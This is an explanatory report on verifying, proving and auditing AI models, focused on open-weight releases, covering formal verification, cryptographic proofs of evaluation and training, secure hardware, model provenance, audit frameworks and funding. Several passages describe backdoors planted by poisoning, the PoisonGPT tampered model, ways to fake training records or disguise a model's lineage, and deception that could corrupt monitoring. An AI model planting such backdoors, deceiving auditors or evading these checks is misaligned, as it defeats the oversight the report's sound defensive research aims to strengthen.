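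*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) explains why a defender could learn to recognise a backdoor trigger that an attacker taught a model through examples. The attacker trains the model on inputs with and without the trigger, each paired with the response it should learn. If this training succeeds, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and obtain a model that also recognises the trigger. If the rule behind the trigger were too difficult to learn from examples, the attacker's training would also have failed.

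Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable, but neither did better than chance when it was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

Kaneko's argument doesn't tell an auditor how to find a backdoor in an unfamiliar model, because it assumes the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which most auditors lack. It also excludes attackers who set the weights directly or choose the randomness used in training, and a dishonest developer could do both. One defense against such a developer that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss is to verify the training itself, including its random numbers, instead of searching the finished weights.

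## What can be proved instead of tested?

A proof about a model's behaviour can cover every input in a stated set, whereas a test shows only how the model behaved on the inputs somebody tried. Cryptographers have also designed proofs that a developer ran a particular test or trained a model on particular data. So far, proofs about behaviour work only for tiny models or narrow claims. Proofs about testing and training can handle larger models, but they are often slow or incomplete.

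### Bounding a network's output

A neural network verifier is a program that proves limits on a network's output for every input in a given region. Suppose one unit of a network receives two numbers, x and y, and outputs:

max(0, 2x − 3y + 0.5)

Let x lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is lowest when x is 0.4 and y is 0.3, which gives 0.4. It is highest when x is 0.6 and y is 0.1, which gives 1.4. These two calculations bound the output for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

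These limits become less precise as the verifier moves through the network. Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit outputs 2x, another outputs x, and a later unit subtracts the second output from the first. The true result is x, so it also lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A verifier that stores only each unit's limits has 0.8 to 1.2 for the first unit and 0.4 to 0.6 for the second, so it can prove only that the result lies between 0.2 and 0.8. After many layers, the limits may be too wide to be useful.

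A verifier can get exact limits by treating a zero output and a positive output from each unit as separate cases. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about a quadrillion cases.

Verifiers are best suited to claims about small changes, for example that slightly altering a photograph won't change how a network labels it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) note that existing proofs about particular models cover only such local claims. They tried to prove how accurate a model is over all its possible inputs.

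### Shorter proofs from understanding a model

Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer and about 8,300 weights. The task has only 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all.

They then looked for proofs that required less computation. By examining the weights, they found that the models paid most attention to the largest number and copied it, and that the order of the numbers hardly mattered. They could therefore check far fewer inputs and assume the worst about whatever they had left out. The table shows average results for three of their 102 proof strategies.

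| Proof strategy | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle strategy took about four million times fewer calculations than checking everything, and the guaranteed accuracy was less than five percentage points lower. The strategy that needed the least computation gave a much weaker guarantee, although the models were just as accurate as before. The explanation didn't account for every detail of the weights, and a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts combine in the worst possible way. With some strategies, the guaranteed accuracy fell almost to zero.

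Language models make both approaches much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, too many to check. Nobody has a complete enough explanation of a model with billions of weights, and each extra layer adds errors that a proof must allow for. Such proofs may be more useful for judging explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes, because a more faithful explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof.

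### The dispute over guaranteed safety

"Harmless" has no exact definition, unlike "the largest of four numbers". *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim. This is precise enough for a mathematical proof, but a model could meet the definition and still give accurate instructions for building a weapon.

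*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or sets an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

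Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't provide enough assurance for very capable systems. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of release. They also point out that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. But engineers could calculate the loads on a bridge, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a language model will do. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are difficult to define formally.

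*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the framework's authors, names two critiques as the most substantive. Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees in the near term.

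A commenter on Dickson's post pointed out that programmers could prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But they couldn't prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of normal requests, because that would require a description of every system the program might affect. Writing such a description for biology would be harder still.

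Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the framework, replied that engineers should design systems they can verify, instead of trying to verify existing ones. He also said that his main aim was to protect infrastructure, such as software and cryptographic keys, against attacks by AI. An untrusted AI could write a program and a proof that it meets a specification, and a simple trusted checker could accept or reject the proof. This is much more achievable than proving that a language model will never cause harm, and the commenter agreed that proofs of a program's own security are within reach.

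Open-weight models pose a further difficulty because the guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues propose covers a whole system, and anyone who downloads the weights can run them outside that system.

### Proving a test score

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model really achieved a reported score. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, designed a method for developers who keep their weights private. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The method works as follows:

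1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, which is a kind of checksum. This commits the developer to one model.
2. The developer runs the model on each test question and produces a proof that the model with that hash gave that answer.
3. Outsiders check the proofs, mark the answers and calculate the score. The developer can instead produce another proof that reveals only the score.
4. A user can later challenge the developer to prove that an answer came from the same model.

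The developer could still prepare the model for questions it knows in advance. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor therefore chooses the questions after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer can't adjust the model to suit them, although it may already have trained the model on similar material.

Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one takes much longer. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes for a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and the file they used to generate the proof was 219 gigabytes. At that speed, one machine would need more than six days to prove the answers to 200 multiple-choice questions. Later systems are faster, as *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) report.

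| Source | Model | Time to produce one proof |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 774 million parameters | 9 minutes |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 6 minutes |
| Liang and colleagues | A model with 13 billion parameters | 2 minutes, main operations only |

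These times are not directly comparable because the hardware and the length of the text differed. Liang and colleagues also timed the main operations separately instead of producing one complete proof. Their method works on a whole-number version of the weights, which could score slightly differently from the original.

Long answers remain a serious obstacle because a model repeats its calculations for every token it writes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Developers could divide the work among many machines, but that wouldn't reduce the total computation.

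### Where such proofs help with open weights

If the weights and the test are public, anyone can rerun the test, so nobody needs a zero-knowledge proof. Proofs are more useful when a run takes too much computation for most people to repeat. Because the weights are public, these proofs don't have to hide them, which may allow methods that need less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that reveals some of the weights and internal values so that a user can check them. This method takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but its proofs are much larger, at about 3.4 megabytes.

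Proofs could also help when an evaluator keeps the questions secret. Outsiders have to trust CAISI's PortBench scores, for example. An evaluator could publish a hash of its question file before a model comes out, report the score afterwards, and release the questions once it no longer needs them. Anyone could then confirm that the questions hadn't changed and rerun the test. (The evaluator should add some random text to the file before computing the hash, so that nobody can confirm a guess at its contents.)

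A zero-knowledge proof would let outsiders check a model's benchmark score while the questions were still secret, but it wouldn't show that the questions were good. For example, a proof of a FrontierMath score from before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark would have been valid, although the score was misleading.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the owner of the computer can't read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test a model when the developer and auditor don't trust each other. The developer sends encrypted weights into the protected area, and the auditor sends encrypted questions and testing code. The processor runs the test and releases only the score, with a signed statement containing hashes of the model, the questions and the code. Anyone can look up the statement in a public log.

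A prototype on Amazon's cloud service ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It had to use ordinary processors with little memory, so the model's weights were compressed to 4 bits. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the 16-bit version scored 58.9% on a graphics processor. The signed score was genuine, but it understated the original model's performance. The prototype also generated only about two tokens per second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor.

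Schnabl and colleagues say that their secure system costs 21.7 times as much as using a graphics processor, but the prices they give, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, differ by a factor of about 48. The figure of 21.7 matches the ratio for ordinary processors without the protected area. They expect the extra cost to fall to as little as five times with graphics processors that have similar protection.

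Everyone involved must trust the company that makes the processors, and researchers have found several ways to attack them. An auditor can make a false score less likely by repeating the test on processors from different companies. But this puts the model and the questions on more machines, and a flaw in any one of them could reveal both.

With an open-weight model, only the test questions need protection, and an evaluator can keep those on its own computers. Secure hardware would mainly reassure the public that the evaluator had reported the score honestly. It could also help when the test data belong to someone else. For example, a hospital could test transcription software on recordings of consultations without giving the evaluator the recordings.

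CAISI is beginning to study such arrangements. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAISI agreed in March 2026 to work with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data without handing it over. They will research how to run evaluations when the data, models or benchmarks must remain confidential, and the results will inform voluntary standards. The announcement contains no results or timetable.

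### Proving how a developer trained a model

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed that developers keep a record of training, with regular checkpoints, the data used between them, and the training settings. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the recorded weights. One purpose was to settle ownership disputes, since a thief would have the final weights but not the record.

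The verifier must accept small mismatches because machines round numbers differently, and it checks only part of the record to save time. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed that a cheat could exploit both features to produce a convincing false record with much less computation than training requires. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how neural networks learn. Several of them had helped invent the original method, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

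In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added a check that takes less compute. They found that a model does unusually well on text it has just seen, then gradually forgets it. If a developer claims to have used certain documents just before a checkpoint, the model should predict those documents better at that checkpoint than at the one before. A verifier can test this on a small sample. The effect appeared in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million.

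The developer must also fix the starting weights and the order of the data in a way that the verifier can confirm. Otherwise the developer could choose a starting point that makes a false record look plausible. The developer has to plan this before training begins, so outsiders can't add the protection to an existing model.

Choi and colleagues' checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computing needed for training. For the Olmo 3 Think model that cost an estimated $2.75 million to train, that would be about $36,000. The verifier must see the training data and the checkpoints. A company may not want to share these, but a fully open release largely provides them.

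Choi and colleagues' method is good at detecting large lies but poor at detecting small ones. Suppose a record has 10,000 segments and a verifier reruns 100 of them at random. If the developer faked 5% of the segments, the verifier has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one fake. If the developer faked a single segment, the chance is 1%. Choi and colleagues accept that a verifier will almost certainly miss a change to a few documents. Since 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, the method offers little protection against backdoors.

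Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle cover every step of training without revealing the data, but they are far too slow. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Their own method avoids this delay by proving only how well the finished model performs. It doesn't show which data the developer used, although the paper's title includes the words "proof of training".

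Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the developer followed the stated process. The proof would still be valid if the stated data contained poisoned documents.

### Tracing a downloaded model

People often download models from someone other than the original developer. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated the risk by editing GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. It then uploaded the altered model, PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under a name that differed from EleutherAI's by one letter. François and colleagues list PoisonGPT among systems deliberately built to spread misinformation, although Mithril presented it as a warning. A general knowledge test would probably miss a single false fact.

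A user can detect such changes by computing the hash of the downloaded file and comparing it with the hash from the original developer. It must come from the developer because an impostor can publish a correct hash of the altered file. Digital signatures make this easier. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Users still need a reliable way to find out which public key belongs to the developer, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign any file.

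Neither method shows that a model is safe. They only show that nobody has changed it since the developer published or signed it.

Many copies differ from the original for good reasons, such as compression to fit on cheaper hardware. Their hashes no longer match the original's, so users need a record of what changed. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the secure processor can compress the model itself and sign a statement linking the original's hash to the compressed version's. A similar record could cover later fine-tuning, but only if everyone who altered the model took part. That is hard to arrange because, as Casper and colleagues note, those people are often in different countries.

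If there is no record, a watermark may help identify the original model. A developer could train a model to give unusual answers to 20 secret prompts. If a suspect copy gave 18 of those answers, the match would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. A watermark in the model's ordinary writing is less dependable when it relies on the software that picks each token, because anyone running downloaded weights can replace that software. People who want to hide a model's origin also have a reason to remove any watermark they find.

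Researchers can also compare two models' weights to see whether one was derived from the other. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so the weights of separately trained models have little in common. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model tends to remain much closer to its ancestor than to any other model. Somebody can disguise this by rearranging a network's units together with their connections, which moves the weights without changing the model's answers, so a comparison has to match up the units first. It will also miss a model trained from scratch on another model's answers. A close match doesn't show what the fine-tuning did, since a copy adapted for translation and a copy with its refusals removed could be equally close to the original.

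## Can external auditing replace disclosure by developers?

Anyone can test a model once its weights are public. Whether this makes it unnecessary for the developer to publish its own tests depends on what the auditor has to work with. An auditor might use only the weights and other public material. Alternatively, the developer might publish very little but show the auditor its records in confidence, which is still disclosure, though only to the auditor.

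### What an auditor can learn without the developer

An auditor who has a model's weights can measure its abilities, see what it refuses, and find out how easily further training changes it, but can learn much less from them about what the developer did.

| Question | What an auditor can do with the weights | What the developer would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model help with a cyberattack? | Test it | Nothing essential |
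| Could someone retrain it to be more dangerous? | Retrain it and test the result | Nothing essential, though records of its own attempts would save work |
| Did the training data include private medical records? | Try to make the model recite them | The data, or a way to search them |
| Which safety tests did the developer run? | Nothing | A complete list |
| Did the model fail any of them? | Run similar tests | The results, including those for earlier versions |
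| Why did the developer consider the release acceptable? | Nothing | Its criteria and a record of the decision |

Disclosing failed tests is particularly valuable because it helps other people decide where to look. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of harmful request and a model helps with ten of them. An auditor who tries 50 kinds at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. If the developer had disclosed those ten, the auditor could test them directly.

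A developer might fix a failure in an earlier version by training the model on the same prompts that exposed it. The released model would then pass that test but might still fail on slightly different prompts, and an auditor who knew about the earlier failure would try those first.

The best argument for relying on outside tests is that users care about what a model does, not what its developer intended. If several competent teams have measured a model's hacking ability, the developer's own figure adds little. This argument is convincing for someone deciding whether to use that model, but less so for someone predicting the company's next release, because a company that missed a danger may act differently next time from one that saw it and published anyway.

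Another difficulty is that most outside tests of open weights happen after publication, when nobody can recall the copies. Only the developer's records can show whether anyone looked for a given problem before release.

### The comparison with financial audits

Some people see an audit as a check on a company's own account of itself, which would make disclosure necessary for any audit. Existing practice largely fits this view. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 audit systems, including those for financial statements, organic food, children's products and nursing homes. All of them gave auditors some access to non-public information.

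In a financial audit, the company prepares its accounts and the auditor compares them with other evidence. If the company says it has $10 million in the bank, the auditor can ask the bank. A debt the company left out is harder to find because the accounts contain no entry to check. The auditor has to look for traces elsewhere, such as interest payments on the loan.

An AI developer can leave tests out of what it discloses. An auditor can rerun a test that the developer reported, but needs other records to discover an unreported one. Suppose records show that the developer's computers ran evaluations for 5,000 hours, but its published tests account for only 2,000. The auditor can ask what happened in the other 3,000. Ordinary readers can't do this, however much the developer publishes, because they don't know what is missing. Auditing can therefore make disclosure more trustworthy.

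The comparison with accounting works less well for the model itself, because anyone with enough hardware can measure what an open-weight model does, whereas nobody outside a company can count its cash. An auditor needs the developer's disclosures mainly to judge whether the developer kept its word, which requires the developer to have made a definite claim. For example, CAISI could measure GLM-5.2's hacking ability but had no claim to check, because Z.AI had published no hacking results for the model.

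### How deep an audit would have to go

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing AI companies. It argues that publication alone can't justify trust in the most capable models, because companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential and readers often need expert help to interpret the rest. Readers can also rarely tell from published results whether a company softened or withheld bad ones.

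The proposed audits would cover whole companies, including their security, internal use of AI and decision-making. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system through a programming interface, some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
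| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of test logs, records of computing use | Selective reporting of good results; carelessness | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and training data, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
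| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, inspections of hardware and premises | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are very uncertain. The paper describes AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommends it for all models less than about a year behind the leading ones, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

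Brundage and colleagues designed the framework for closed models and say that only part of it applies to open-weight ones. Published weights give an auditor the complete view of the finished model that the framework reserves for AAL-3. But without the developer's cooperation, the auditor lacks even the interviews and written statements that come with AAL-1, and might learn almost nothing about the company despite examining the model in great detail.

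Findings about open models also go out of date differently from findings about closed ones. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when the product changes, since a company can update a closed model within days. Published weights never change, so an accurate measurement of the model's behaviour in a particular set-up stays accurate. But a finding that testers could not make the model dangerous may go out of date, because other people may invent better ways to modify it.

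Cost is a greater obstacle for small developers. An AAL-1 audit at the estimated price would add 11–22% to the $2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues calculated for training the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model. Public weights should make the technical part of an audit cheaper, and a model well behind the leading ones may not need such an audit. Publishing test logs that a developer already has would still cost far less.

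### Keeping hazardous details private

Some evidence about a model would help attackers. A full account of how testers restored a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, for example, could show others how to do the same. The developer could show this material to an auditor and publish only the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that company boards, and sometimes regulators, receive the complete report while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The EU's Code of Practice already works somewhat like this, since signatories send the AI Office a report that they mostly don't have to publish.

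Security researchers usually give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants a similar delay for outside safety assessors. The delay works less well for open weights because a fix doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded, so a confidential audit is most useful before the weights are public.

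Often only a small part of the information a developer could disclose is hazardous. A developer can withhold attack prompts and training recipes while still saying which risks it tested, who ran the tests, how many attempts they made, what they found, and what result would have stopped the release. OpenAI published much of this information about its attempts to make gpt-oss dangerous.

Companies can also use confidentiality to protect their reputations. Raji and colleagues describe an audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, by the consulting firm ORCAA, which HireVue had hired. HireVue controlled the audit's scope and the publicity about its results, and people who wanted to read them had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Other audits can also stay private, since only three of the ten third-party audit systems in the survey required anyone to make the contents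 public in some form.

OpenAI's principles also allow developers to request redactions. An auditor could limit the risk of abuse by stating what each redaction concerns and whether it hides anything that affects the conclusion. Readers would still have to trust the auditor's judgement, but they would know how much they were relying on it.

### One auditor or many outsiders

When a developer publishes its evidence, readers don't have to depend on the competence of a single auditor, who may overlook serious problems. For example, Raji and colleagues recount that NIST regularly tested facial recognition software but for years did not measure whether it worked equally well for different groups of people. NIST began to do so after Gender Shades, an outside audit by the Algorithmic Justice League. It found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to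 be misidentified.

Several weak checks can together catch more flaws than one strong check. If an auditor has a 70% chance of noticing a flaw, and ten outsiders each have an independent 20% chance, at least one outsider will notice it 89% of the time. However, outsiders often use the same public tests. If all ten run the same benchmark, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and their combined chance of noticing a given flaw could be little better than 20%.

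Public access doesn't guarantee careful scrutiny. SWE-bench Verified had been available since 2024 when OpenAI reported in 2026 that many of the problems it re-examined were faulty. Outsiders, however many there are, also can't examine records that only the company holds. An auditor with access to the company's computing records could find an unreported test that people with only the weights would miss.

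Auditors also have to disclose how they worked, or readers can't judge their results. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what outside assessments need to report:

- the exact system they tested;
- the tools it could use and the software that ran the test;
- how they tried to bring out its abilities;
- the resources available for the test;
- how they checked that the results were valid.

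OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside tests as "additional evidence" for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI evidently doesn't expect these tests to replace its own reports, though it isn't a neutral judge of how much scrutiny it needs. It has also published information about its confidentiality and publication terms with testers, which helps readers judge whether a tester who reported no problems was free to report any.

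### Who chooses the auditor?

In six of the ten third-party systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed, the audited company chose and paid its own auditor. There is good evidence that this makes audits less reliable. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors produced more accurate reports when paid from a central pool instead of by the firms they inspected. Car owners who can choose their inspectors tend to pick lenient ones.

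Familiarity can have a similar effect. One analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that auditing firms were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before. But auditors need time to learn how a company works, so replacing them frequently has drawbacks. The evidence on compulsory rotation is mixed.

Auditors may also see only what the company wants them to. One study of PricewaterhouseCoopers' labour monitoring found that the firm's audits missed several major violations. It attributed this partly to managers screening information and interviews in advance. Raji and colleagues conclude that an external audit may be no better than one the company does itself if the company chooses the auditor and decides what the auditor may see, and little action is required afterwards.

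Open weights avoid much of this problem for tests of the model. An evaluator whom the developer would never have hired can download it, and the developer can't end the evaluation by withdrawing access. Anyone who distrusts the result can ask another team to repeat the test. But for an audit of training records or release decisions, the company still controls access, so who appoints the auditor matters as much as ever. Raji and colleagues favour having a regulator or accreditation body appoint the auditor, with an oversight board to set rules and discipline auditors who break them.

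### Legal protection for outside testers

People who test AI systems without permission can face retaliation. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivered advertisements, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Raji and colleagues cite both cases as examples of the risks to outside auditors.

Testers of language models have had similar but milder problems. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of the research that uncovers safety flaws. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney during public-interest work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Losing accounts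 without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

Much of the paper's evidence about how this affects research comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. The sample leaves out people who never started such work because they feared the consequences, so it can't show how much research the rules prevented.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who tested its models in good faith and followed agreed rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, and would offer an independent review of research proposals and a way to appeal against suspensions. They insisted that companies should not alone decide who had acted in good faith. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing legal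 protection to academic research on model safety.

Someone who runs downloaded weights doesn't need an account that the developer could suspend. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason researchers liked working with Llama models. Testing on one's own machine probably also removes most of the risk under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation.

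External testers still face some legal risks. As of March 2024, a user could lose the right to use Llama 2 if its outputs became part of a lawsuit over intellectual property. Meta also reserved the right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. A permissive licence such as MIT gives the developer fewer grounds for objecting to their work.

A company can't waive criminal law, whatever its licence says. In some places, it is illegal to generate certain images even to test whether a model will produce them. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, protect responsible testers. This would help researchers studying open image models.

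A hosting company can still ban the accounts of outsiders who rent access to an open model, and a promise from the original developer would not bind that company.

### Do current arrangements reach open models?

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that outlined a voluntary programme for companies to submit advanced models for government review. On 4 August, officials told developers that open-weight models would not be tested under the programme, according to two unnamed sources in The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the exemption included Chinese models and that the government might never publish the rules.

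The exemption may not have lasted. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported on 13 August that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models in its pre-release cybersecurity tests. Both accounts describe unpublished rules, so it is hard for outsiders to know what the government expects of developers.

Companies and officials disagree about what the policy should be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants compulsory government safety reviews for open and closed models, while Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that open-weight models help make AI more secure. Both have commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with open models and Nvidia publishes them. The Straits Times also quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that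 formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

Under an exemption, the government could still test open models, since CAISI can download their weights, as it has done before. It would mainly lose an agreed opportunity to test an American model, such as one from Meta or Nvidia, before release, when the company could still decide not to publish it.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside assessors examine its models earlier in development and published guidance on what they should look at. Constantin reports that the guidance includes safety cases covering training, evaluation, internal use and release. Assessors would ask whether the evidence supports the company's claims, whether staff followed the conditions they had set, and whether training rewarded deception. Outsiders can't answer the last two questions from a model's weights, so such an assessment would add information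 even for an open model.

Under the guidance, assessors should also test whether the company's safeguards withstand jailbreaks, using "grey box" access (more than a chat window but less than a complete view of the system). This test is less useful for open-weight models, because assessors can already examine those completely and users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI's main products are closed, so these promises would help people judge an open release only if the company also kept them for its open-weight models.

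Under EU law, testing and reporting duties for models with systemic risk apply whether or not the weights are public.

### Developers who do not cooperate

Voluntary commitments by American companies cover only some of the models people use. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all AI users, but the figure shows that these models are widely used.

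If a developer publishes no safety results and doesn't answer questions, outside testing is the only evidence available, but it can still be good evidence. CAISI needed no explanation from Z.AI to establish that GLM-5.2 would turn known software flaws into working attacks. Evaluators in this position should also list what the developer has not disclosed. Otherwise readers may assume that nobody found a problem in areas that outsiders couldn't check.

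Developers that release their weights for free are hard to pressure into accepting audits. Brundage and colleagues hope that government buyers, insurers and investors will persuade companies to accept them, but this is most likely to work on companies that sell access to their models. A hospital that downloads free weights may never deal with the developer and has no contract under which to demand records. Companies that host open models for paying customers have more influence, and they could ask to see a developer's test results before offering its model.

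The hospital also has information to disclose. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that the debate about auditing strengthens the case for examining more than the model, such as what an agent has permission to do. Even a developer that published everything could not tell a patient whether the hospital had switched off a filter or let the software change medical records without a doctor's approval.

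## Who pays for this research, and how large is the shortfall?

The funding gap for open models is the cost of the checks people want minus the money available for them. Calculating it requires deciding which checks to run on how many models, then finding out how much existing money already goes to such work. No sound estimate seems to exist. Funders rarely separate open-weight models from the rest of their spending on AI safety, and few testers publish their costs. Published figures allow a rough estimate of the cost, but they provide much less information about the money available.

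### Known funding

Governments run the two largest testing programmes with published budgets. DSIT (2025), the British department that contains UK AISI, planned the institute's budget to 2030 at a level meant to maintain its current work. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a later increase. The US Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI also received $10 million in each of the previous two years. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's current budget slightly higher and describe the increase NIST has requested.

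Companies and philanthropists pay for much of the rest. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a grant to the Alignment Project, a fund UK AISI created for research on keeping AI systems' behaviour in line with human intentions. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a smaller UK AISI fund. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names the nonprofit's main backers, including Coefficient Giving and the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists large donations to the organisation. RAND's *Canary* describes a project with the nonprofit METR to evaluate leading models before release.

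The smallest sum in the table went to Netan Mangal, an engineer, for a public safety index of open-weight models. Mangal sought the money on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects.

| Recipient | Date or period | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 2025/26 | £66 million | Safety at large, including evaluation | DSIT |
| UK AISI | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | Safety at large, including evaluation | DSIT |
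| UK AISI | Announced October 2026 | £120 million extra | Safety at large, including evaluation | The Straits Times |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | $10–11 million | Evaluation in general | FedScoop; Gates and Szakal |
| CAISI | Requested for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Evaluation in general | Gates and Szakal |
| Alignment Project | Undated | Over £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI | Safety at large | OpenAI |
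| UK AISI Challenge Fund | Undated | £5 million | Safety at large | Government Technology |
| FAR.AI | 2025 | Over $30 million | Safety at large | *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* |
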